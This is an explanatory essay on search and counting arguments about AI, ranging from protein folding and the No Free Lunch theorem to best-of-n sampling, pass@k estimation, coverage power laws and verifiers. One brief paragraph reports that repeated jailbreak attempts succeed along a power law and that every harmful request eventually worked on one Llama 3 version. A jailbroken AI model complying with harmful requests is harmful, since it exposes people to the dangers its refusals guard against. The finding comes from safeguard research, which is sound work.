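A protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape to do its job. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that it can't find that shape by trying them all. A chain with 100 joints, each with three possible positions, has $3^{100}$ shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Even at $10^{13}$ shapes a second, going through them would take more than $10^{27}$ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. This is called Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal himself concluded that proteins don't search at random, and that attractions between neighbouring parts of the chain form quickly and guide the rest of the folding.

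In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that a small energy penalty for wrong positions is enough to guide a protein to its folded shape. As a simplified example, suppose each joint is in its correct position four-fifths of the time instead of a third of the time, whatever the other joints are doing. The chance that all 100 are right rises from 1 in $5 \times 10^{47}$ to 1 in $5 \times 10^9$. At $10^{13}$ shapes a second, finding the correct shape takes about half a millisecond. Real joints affect one another, so this isn't a model of any actual protein, but it shows how a mild preference at each joint can make up for a huge number of possible shapes.

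In standard simplified models, finding the best shape for an arbitrary protein chain is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in all cases. The LessWrong essay *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* reconciles this with the folding of natural proteins by pointing out that they are a small and very regular subset of the possible chains, already filtered by evolution. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from known structures within that subset. The hardness result for arbitrary chains therefore doesn't show that natural proteins are hard cases, nor does AlphaFold's success show that folding was always easy.

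### The No Free Lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to rule out any advantage over brute force. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem *f* gives every candidate a score. A search method *a* picks candidates one at a time, may use all the scores it has seen so far, and never tries the same candidate twice. Let *d* be the list of the first *m* scores it finds. Then for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list *d*,

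$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible problem. If all problems count equally, all methods do equally well on average. That includes brute-force search, and even a method that deliberately moves away from high scores.

For example, with three candidates A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. If A scores 1, four problems remain, and B scores 1 in exactly two of them, so A's score gives no information about B. The same would be true of the $10^{40}$ strings in the Weasel program's search space if their scores were assigned at random. The neighbours of a high-scoring string would be no better than average, so keeping the best copy would not help find a better one.

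The theorem is mathematically correct, but it assumes that every problem counts equally, which isn't true of the problems people want to solve. In almost all the problems in the sum, the scores follow no pattern. Describing one of these problems takes a table with an entry for every candidate, whereas "count the matching characters" fits on one line. In problems with short descriptions, similar candidates often have similar scores. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, for a set of problems that all count equally, the theorem holds only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. The safes people build don't meet this condition, because shuffling the responses of the clicking safe would produce a lock whose clicks gave no information about the combination.

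The theorem therefore implies little about the limits of AI, though people have cited it as if it did. They include the AI researcher François Chollet, in an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, is impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to this use of the theorem. It shows only that nobody can beat brute force on random instances, which Aaronson called trivial in *Quickies*. It is still a useful warning that a heuristic works only if it suits the problem. A short description also doesn't guarantee that partial progress will show. The rules of a good cipher, for example, fit on a few pages, but the output looks like noise.

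### The Library of Turing

A counting argument is the claim that nobody can find something because the space is vast and solutions are rare. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt made one about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing", 2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. He imagines a version of Borges's library in which every volume contains a computer program. Nearly all the programs are junk, but if thinking is a form of computation, one of them answers questions just as Einstein would have, and another is probably far superior to any human brain. Husfeldt accepts that this "monster" exists but denies that we will run into it.

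His arithmetic begins with a program of 23 characters that prints "Hello, world!". With an alphabet of 128 characters, a computer that had examined a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished those of 13 characters. The arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning would imply that nobody can write "Hello, world!", and beginners write it in their first lesson. The mathematician Olle Häggström made this point in his reply, *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), arguing that we could not write useful programs at all if the library of possible programs had no structure. He compared the argument with that of William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design who tried to prove Darwinian evolution impossible by quietly assuming that the space of DNA sequences has no structure.

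Häggström added that Husfeldt, unlike Dembski, hid nothing. Husfeldt acknowledged that evolution found a path through the library, by small improvements, from very simple brains to ours, but he claimed that nobody knows how to recognise that path or follow it efficiently. He thought machine learning "an unlikely pathway", and pointed to the many innocent-looking problems for which decades of research had found nothing better than exhaustive search. Häggström agreed that such problems exist but didn't see why finding a superintelligent program should require solving them. He argued that programmers can imitate evolution's small steps and can also use their own intelligence to make larger ones.

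At that stage the two men were comparing intuitions. Husfeldt conceded as much when he wrote that he was betting the future of civilisation on the hardness of a problem he couldn't define. Machine learning has since become the main way of making AI more capable. Training a model to predict text provides the kind of slope he couldn't see in 2015, because the score shows whether a small change has helped. This counts against his forecast about the pathway, but it doesn't prove that the slope leads all the way to his monster.

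They also disagreed about simulating a brain. Bostrom had written that after simulating a tiny brain, the problem of larger ones "reduces to one of scaling", and Husfeldt replied that scaling is the problem. Häggström saw no reason for the work to grow exponentially with the size of the brain. In the comments Husfeldt agreed that it needn't, but argued that even growth with the square of the number of neurons could be too much. Assuming a billion neurons and 100 updates a second, he estimated that a simulation would need 100 billion computers. Another reader pointed out that a neuron has only about 1,000 connections, so there is no need to calculate the effect of every neuron on every other. On Husfeldt's other assumptions, that cuts the requirement to about 100,000 computers, and neither estimate depends on the number of possible brains.

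### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal argument of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the task's size. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

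Their proof gives an imaginary engineer every advantage. The engineer can draw perfect examples of human behaviour, free of charge, and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that does slightly better than choosing at random:

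$$\Pr_s\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is the required margin over chance. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

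Van Rooij and colleagues connect this task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of *n* bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label, or no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver must say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard.

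Suppose someone has a fast learning method for the engineer's task. We could give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat this several times, and keep the best program. That program will beat chance if and only if a perfect predictor exists, so the method would let us solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly. Most experts believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast learning method exists.

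The proof goes wrong when it applies the engineer's method to the puzzle's data. That method only had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings and labels can come from almost any source that a computer can efficiently sample, including a cipher. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this change in the data as the central flaw. The main text of the original paper describes the data as human behaviour, while its appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". Under the appendix's requirement the proof is valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known, at least roughly, since the 1980s.

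Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same reasoning would prove that learning to label the photographs is intractable too, yet researchers trained a computer to do it in 2012. A simpler example is telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. There are about $10^{24,000}$ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, but a computer can still learn the rule from a modest number of examples because the rule is simple.

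Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the real task must be harder still, because their engineer has perfect data and a very low bar to clear. But their engineer must also succeed on every source of data, which makes the task harder than the real one in that respect. The choice of sources matters a great deal in learning theory. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (2026) argues that the usual definition of learnability is too demanding because it includes data that no computer could efficiently generate. Human behaviour is a much narrower category than data that a computer can generate.

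Finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable wouldn't necessarily repair the proof. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without that key. But other people couldn't either, so failing at this wouldn't make a machine any less human-like. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour hard to learn, not that it is easy. A proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to rule out learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the episode to illustrate the value of stating arguments formally, which makes their flaws easier to locate.

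Gyges attacks a different part of the case, the claim that a 15-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations. He calls this the core of the argument, which isn't quite right, since the proof doesn't use the number. His objection is still good. Nearly all of those situations are nonsense that would never come up, and even a phone's autocorrect beats chance without checking every possibility. About 900 yes-or-no choices in a row are enough to produce $10^{270}$ possibilities. Someone in a conversation makes such choices one after another and never has to search through all possible conversations.

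Measurements of language models also count against applying the theorem to people. Writing the next few letters of a story is human behaviour, and the text so far is the situation. Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token on Reddit stories, which means that a model sampling from its own probabilities matches the human author's next token at least 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.002% for choosing blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions in many kinds of writing improved as the preceding text grew to thousands of characters, whereas Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in very simple situations and expect failure as situations grow more complex. Matching a token is much less than behaving like a person for a quarter of an hour, and careful tests may well expose the difference, but the theorem's standard is only slightly better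 than chance.

Gyges finds the same mistake in some arguments that AI is bound to be deadly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of that view, has stressed the enormous size of the space of possible minds and called it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, however its makers trained it. Gyges replies that developers don't draw minds at random but start from existing systems and human data and move in steps. This is a fair objection to estimates based only on the size of the space, but it leaves open where the steps lead. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe.

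### Hard problems and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Husfeldt's point about hard problems doesn't depend on a random draw, so it needs a separate answer. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. With 85,900 cities there are more than $10^{386,000}$ possible routes, far more than there are texts as long as *Hamlet*. Yet Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that people have found the shortest route for a set of that size. By 2007, they also had a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

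Partial progress is easy to see on this problem. A program can remove two links of a route, reconnect the pieces the other way, and check whether the route is shorter. It can also calculate a length that no route in a large group can beat, and discard the whole group if it has already found a shorter route. NP-hardness means only that no method solves every instance quickly, assuming that P and NP differ. The instances that matter in practice may be easier, or an answer close to the best may be good enough. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that any such limit would plausibly apply to human brains as much as to computers. A machine can outperform people with imperfect heuristics, as long as they are better than ours.

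Husfeldt based his claim about hard problems on two unproved hypotheses. One is that P is not equal to NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The other is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to make each of *n* variables true or false so that they satisfy a list of three-term conditions, such as "x or y or not z", or to establish that this is impossible. Brute force tries all $2^n$ combinations. Faster methods had reduced this to about $1.31^n$, but the hypothesis holds that the growth will always be exponential, with every method needing at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some constant $c > 0$.

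The hypothesis is false, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reporting that one of its models had found the central algorithm without human input. The new algorithms run in subexponential time, which means the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. In the following table, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is an example of such growth, not the running time of the new algorithms, and $n^3$ is an example of polynomial growth.

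| Number of variables | Brute force, $2^n$ | Earlier methods, about $1.31^n$ | A subexponential example, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ | A polynomial example, $n^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{30}$ | about $10^{12}$ | 1,000 | $10^6$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{3,010}$ | about $10^{1,170}$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{301,030}$ | about $10^{117,000}$ | $10^{301}$ | $10^{18}$ |

The result removes one of Husfeldt's two supports, and it is awkward for him that systems built by machine learning found the shortcut. Theorists had also shown that many other problems are hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Those problems haven't all become easy, but theorists have lost that reason for thinking them hard.

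The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP. In the table, subexponential growth still becomes unmanageable at a million variables, whereas polynomial growth doesn't. 3-SAT and the puzzle that van Rooij and colleagues used both remain NP-hard, so the refutation doesn't affect their proof. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), still saw no good approach to P versus NP in December. A better growth rate also doesn't by itself show that the new algorithms are faster on formulas of the size that engineers deal with.

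Proving that no shortcut exists is difficult because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including undiscovered ones. In 2025 an article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed such a proof for SAT, the general form of the problem. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all SAT algorithms. A long record of failed attempts is even weaker evidence, as the refutation of October 2026 showed.

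### Searches that reveal nothing

The strongest remaining form of the counting argument is about particular problems. Suppose there are *N* equally likely candidates, exactly one of them is the solution, and a searcher can learn nothing about a candidate except whether it is the right one. Each failure then eliminates one candidate and gives no information about the others. It makes no difference in what order the searcher tries them, and the average is $(N+1)/2$ tries for anyone who avoids repeats. A genius opens the silent safe no sooner than a patient fool. (A quantum computer that could test many combinations in superposition would need only about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, which for the safe is still ten billion.)

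Cipher designers try to hide partial progress. With a good cipher, a key that is right in 127 of its 128 bits produces text as garbled as any other wrong key does, so an attacker can't tell that the guess was close. There are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible 128-bit keys. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, described a world in which AI and other advances bring most of the practical benefits of P = NP while codes stay unbreakable. Both could happen because routes, proteins and sentences have structure that a search can use, while cipher designers try to leave none.

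Nobody has proved that any practical cipher lacks a shortcut. A general proof of this kind would also show that P is not equal to NP. So when a problem seems to give no sign of partial progress, it may have no usable structure, or it may give signs that nobody has noticed yet. More intelligence would help only in the second case. Partial progress may not always show in some scientific problems either. A tiny change can make a drug molecule lose its effect, so a chemist who is one atom away from a cure may see no sign of being close.

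Even then, intelligence can help a searcher avoid the search. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained encrypted information without solving the mathematical problem behind the code: intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware, stealing keys, and exploiting software bugs. Similarly, a thief who can't hear clicks may still find the combination written down in the owner's desk.

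## Drawing many attempts and keeping the best

The simplest way to search with a language model is best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* complete answers, each from scratch, and a verifier picks the best one. As in the monkeys' search, no attempt builds on progress made in an earlier one, so success depends on how good the model is at generating answers.

Repeating an attempt helps only if the answers differ, and a setting called the temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature *T*, the sampler raises the model's probability for each possible next token to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 99% and 1%, and a temperature of 2 to 75% and 25%. Near zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all *n* answers are the same. At very high temperatures, every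 token becomes about equally likely, and the model produces random text like the typing monkeys. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) sampled at a temperature of 0.8 when comparing small and large models in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*.

Suppose for now that the verifier is faultless. (Without one, people fall back on the commonest answer or a learned score, which can pick wrong answers.) The search then succeeds if at least one attempt is correct. For *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the monkeys' formula gives the chance of this, which researchers call pass@k:

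$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a language model, the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds may be large enough to make repeated attempts practical. If *p* is 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. If *p* is $10^{-9}$, a thousand attempts give a one-in-a-million chance, and reaching 63% takes a billion. At 0.7 cents an attempt, a 63% chance costs about $7 in the first case and about $7 million in the second. Someone who made 100 attempts in each case would probably see only failures in both.

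### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers draw *N* attempts and count the correct ones, *C*. Putting *C*/*N* into the formula in place of *p* gives an answer that is too low on average. A better method is to ask how often a random selection of *k* of the *N* attempts would include a correct one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The bottom of the fraction counts all the ways to choose *k* attempts, and the top counts the ways to choose only wrong ones. With one correct attempt out of ten, half of all selections of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, compared with 41% from the cruder method. Mark Chen and colleagues published this estimator in 2021. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, but it works only when *k* is no larger than *N*, so ten attempts can't be used to estimate pass@1,000.

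Averaging pass@k over a set of problems gives the coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

### Large Language Monkeys

The best-known study of coverage, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), tested models on school and competition mathematics, programming contests, formal proofs in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step), and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. It drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from models that included Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia in several sizes.

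On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The single-attempt record at the time was 43%, held by a system that combined two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now long out of date, but these results showed that many attempts by a weak model can beat one attempt by a strong one.

The "monkeys" of the title are language models that use what they learned in training, unlike blind typists. In each attempt on SWE-bench Lite, the model looked through a program's files and edited one of them, and about one attempt in six succeeded. The Pythia results show how much the model's knowledge matters. These models solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because their training included less code. Gemma-2B, also a small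 model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000.

Some of the gains on mathematics are less impressive than they look. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 0.27% of competition problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. An attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched, and many of these answers are short numbers, so some guesses will be right by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school problems in which a better model, Llama-3-8B, had reached the correct answer, and they found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. This doesn't show that Pythia's reasoning was sound too.

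### Why coverage follows a power law

On any single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with *k*. The average over many problems improves much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often roughly follows

$$-\ln(\text{coverage}) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the set of problems. This is a power law, under which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left-hand side by the same factor.

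Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to how widely problems vary in difficulty. Half the problems in a set might have a success rate of 1 in 10, a quarter 1 in 100, an eighth 1 in 1,000, and so on. Ten attempts at each problem would then leave 65% of the set unsolved, 100 would leave 33%, 1,000 would leave 16%, and 10,000 would leave 8%. Each tenfold increase solves most of one group but few of the harder problems, so the unsolved share only halves. On a single problem with a success rate of 1 in 10, by contrast, going from 10 attempts to 100 cuts the chance that every attempt fails from 35% to 0.003%.

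The general derivation is short. Let $f(p)$ describe how the success rates are distributed over the problems. The share still unsolved after *k* attempts is

$$U(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

For large *k*, only problems with a tiny *p* contribute, and for those $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$. If $f(p)$ is close to $C p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, then

$$U(k)\approx C\int_0^\infty p^{\,b-1}e^{-pk}\,dp = \frac{C\,\Gamma(b)}{k^{\,b}},$$

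where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant for any given *b*. When *U* is small, it is almost equal to $-\ln(\text{coverage})$, which gives the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law can appear only if the success rates pile up near zero in this way.

Attempts to "jailbreak" AI systems, which try to make them comply with harmful requests they are trained to refuse, provided a test of this explanation. Success against most systems followed a power law, but success against one version of Llama 3 rose faster. Every request eventually worked on that model, so no group of extremely hard cases slowed the average down.

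Because problems vary in difficulty, it is also a mistake to put their average success rate into the formula for a single problem. In the imaginary set above, the average is about 5%, so the formula would give 99.6% as the share of problems solved in 100 attempts, while the true share is 67%.

### Forecasting from a small sample

The shape of the curve comes from the spread of success rates, so a modest number of attempts can help predict the result of a much larger number. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that fitting a straight line to coverage at small *k* on logarithmic scales and extending it works badly, sometimes predicting coverage above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent evidence, and the power law may not hold yet at small *k*.

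Their alternative is to estimate the spread directly. They assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They then choose the values that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. The forecast is

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where *B* is the beta function, which most statistical software can calculate. If the fit gives $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, for example, the forecast is 20% for one attempt, 71% for 100 and 91% for 10,000.

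Kazdan and colleagues also give each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, because the forecast for large *k* depends almost entirely on the hard problems. They tested the method on sets of 100 to 200 problems for which other researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts each, and its forecasts came closest to the recorded results.

The beta distribution can mislead on very hard problems because it gives every problem some chance of success, however small, so its forecast always approaches 100% eventually. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that if a model can never solve some share of the problems, coverage levels off at the share it can solve. These cases are hard to tell apart with a small sample. A hundred failures in a row are still quite compatible with a success rate of 2%, and they can't show whether the true rate is one in a thousand or zero.

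### When to stop and use a better model

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per solution is *c*/*p*. A model that costs 20 times as much per attempt is therefore cheaper per solution if it is more than 20 times as likely to succeed. The comparison depends on each model's chance of solving the specific problem, and a run of failures changes it because the problem is then probably harder than average.

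The beta distribution puts a number on this. After *f* failures and no success, the estimated chance that the next attempt works is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+f}.$$

With the values above, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 20% at the start to 2.2% after 10 failures and 0.25% after 100. At one cent an attempt, the expected price of a solution rises from 5 cents to 45 cents to $4. Suppose a stronger model costs $1 an attempt and solves half of the problems that the cheaper one has failed to solve, so that it costs $2 per solution. Switching then makes sense after about 50 failures.

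Several studies have compared many cheap attempts with one expensive attempt. Brown and colleagues calculated the cost of attempting the SWE-bench Lite problems at 2024 prices. Galanti and colleagues compared models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming tasks, and used the tests visible to the programmer to choose among eight attempts by the smaller model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared Tmax-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, with the far larger GLM-5.2 on tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer.

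| Tasks | Smaller or cheaper model | Stronger model, one attempt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (Brown and colleagues) | 29.6% with 5 attempts | 26.7% | $10.80 against $51 in total |
| LiveCodeBench, contest programming (Galanti and colleagues) | 27.5% with 8 attempts | 27.1% | smaller model 5.9 times faster |
| BigCodeBench, practical programming (Galanti and colleagues) | 62.7% with 8 attempts | 56.6% | smaller model 1.3 times faster |
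| TBLite, command-line tasks (Suvarna and colleagues) | 84.0% with 32 attempts | 72.8% | not compared |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, harder command-line tasks (Suvarna and colleagues) | 61.8% with 32 attempts | 62.3% | not compared |

Eight attempts by a small model can take less time than one by a larger model. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation. The chip can then use those parameters for several attempts at once. On one set of tasks, Galanti and colleagues found that the small model took only 1.73 times as long to make eight attempts as to make one. The advantage is smaller in a busy data centre, where other users' requests would fill the idle capacity, and it disappears as the number of attempts grows. On Apple laptop chips, a model with 3 billion parameters needed 16 attempts to match one with 14 billion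 on LiveCodeBench, and with that many attempts it was slower and used more energy.

The stronger model can also make more than one attempt. With 32 attempts each on TBLite, GLM-5.2 reached 92%, compared with 84% for Tmax-9B. On one task from the harder set, another 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed all 32 times, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. A model's estimate of its own chance of success is a poor guide to when to switch to a stronger model. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate before starting that task was 88%.

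### Problems that more attempts don't solve

For some problems, the success rate is so low that no practical number of attempts will help. Galanti and colleagues found no correct program for 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks after 500 attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a similar test of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess. One run solved 29%, and 32 runs together solved 46%. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points, but the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI then tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each and solved none of them.

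That doesn't prove the ten problems were impossible for GPT-5. As Epoch AI notes, a model with an even chance of getting each of ten steps right will succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts, and it needs about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. But someone with a fixed budget has to treat such a problem as unsolvable long before 709 attempts.

*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, May 2026) estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro solved 0.4% of minor open problems at the first attempt. Rybin asks whether this means that the model can solve 0.4% of the problems, or that it can solve any of them 0.4% of the time. A thousand attempts at each problem would solve 98% of them in the second case but would add nothing in the first. Rybin thought the first interpretation was mostly right but wanted more experiments.

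Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and selected for their importance and difficulty. A solution counts only if its proof passes a check in Lean, which is about as close to faultless as any verifier. Over repeated attempts with varying budgets, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved five problems. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on those five and failed in all 172 attempts on the rest.

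If each unsolved problem had a 5% success rate per attempt, the chance of all 172 attempts failing would have been about 1 in 7,000. With a 1% rate, they would all fail 18% of the time, so the results don't rule that rate out. At an average price of over $1,100 per attempt, though, a 1% success rate means more than $100,000 per solution. On this evidence, Astra could solve a few of the problems fairly reliably, so its successes were not rare strokes of luck. A better model would probably have been a better investment than more attempts at the unsolved problems.

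The cost of a search includes its failed attempts. No successful attempt on the Erdős problems cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Rybin estimates that OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, cost less than $100, but that figure covers only the reasoning that led to the published proof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out how many attempts were made and how much computing they used.

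### Longer reasoning or more attempts

A budget can also go toward longer attempts, since reasoning models can write out more or less of their working before they answer. When *p* is small, two independent attempts have almost twice the chance of success of one, so making a single attempt twice as long is worthwhile only if it at least roughly doubles *p*.

Writing out the steps of a problem can help far more than drawing extra attempts when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, and a model that doesn't write them down has an even chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, while a model with room to write out every step may succeed nearly every time. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that such an exponential advantage exists for certain problems about whether points in a network are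 connected, and confirmed it in experiments. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern on long step-by-step tasks, where a majority vote among many short answers did worse than written-out reasoning that used the same number of tokens. A perfect verifier would have done better than the vote at picking correct answers from the short attempts.

Once an attempt is long enough to finish the job, making it longer helps much less. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), several separate lines of reasoning within 16,000 tokens gave about 22% higher accuracy than pushing a model to keep thinking. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that, for the same number of tokens, separate attempts raised coverage more than repeated revision did.

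Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts with chains in which the model saw its earlier answers and tried again. The independent attempts did better on mathematics and programming, even when a perfect verifier chose the best answer from each chain. The models explored less after seeing an earlier answer. They wrote less reasoning, and their new answers resembled the old ones more closely than independent answers resembled each other. On one competition problem whose answer is 735, a model gave 147 at its seventh attempt, then repeated the same faulty argument and answer at its eighth. Input length didn't explain the gap, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt didn't lower accuracy.

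## Checking what the verifier accepts

Coverage counts correct answers that nobody may be able to identify, just as the monkey story assumes that somebody will recognise *Hamlet*. Suppose a proofreader checks the monkeys' work and accepts one in a thousand of the copies that have a single wrong letter. For every correct copy, the monkeys type on average 3.25 million copies with exactly one wrong letter, and the proofreader accepts about 3,250 of those. Even without counting copies with more mistakes, fewer than one in 3,000 accepted copies is correct, and more typing doesn't improve that ratio.

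### When checking is easier than finding

Many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Finding a factor of 1,022,117 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 169 attempts, but confirming that 1,009 × 1,013 is right takes one multiplication. Likewise, checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem takes a single pass through the problem's conditions. A search can go through a great many failures if rejecting each one takes almost no computation.

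Claims that something doesn't exist are usually harder to check than claims that it does. A program can pass any number of tests and still have a bug that a single failing input would reveal. An answer given without reasons can also be as hard to check as the problem is to solve. If a model answers a competition problem with only "735", a reader without an answer key may have to solve the problem too.

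Written reasoning helps, though it is often easier to confirm a particular error than to confirm that there are none. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a verifier that uses this difference. It cuts a mathematical solution into pieces, proposes specific errors in each, and takes 16 votes on whether each proposed error is real.

### The main kinds of verifier

The table lists common verifiers in rough order of reliability. The order can change from task to task.

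| Verifier | What acceptance shows | Typical mistakes | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from its stated assumptions | The formal statement isn't the intended one; bugs in the checker | Seconds to hours of computing |
| Real-world outcome | It worked on this occasion | Luck; harm that appears later | Often days to years, and some trials allow no second attempt |
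| Test suite | The program works on the tested inputs | Errors on untested inputs | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Human judgement | It convinced a knowledgeable reader | Overlooked gaps; tiredness | Minutes to weeks of skilled work |
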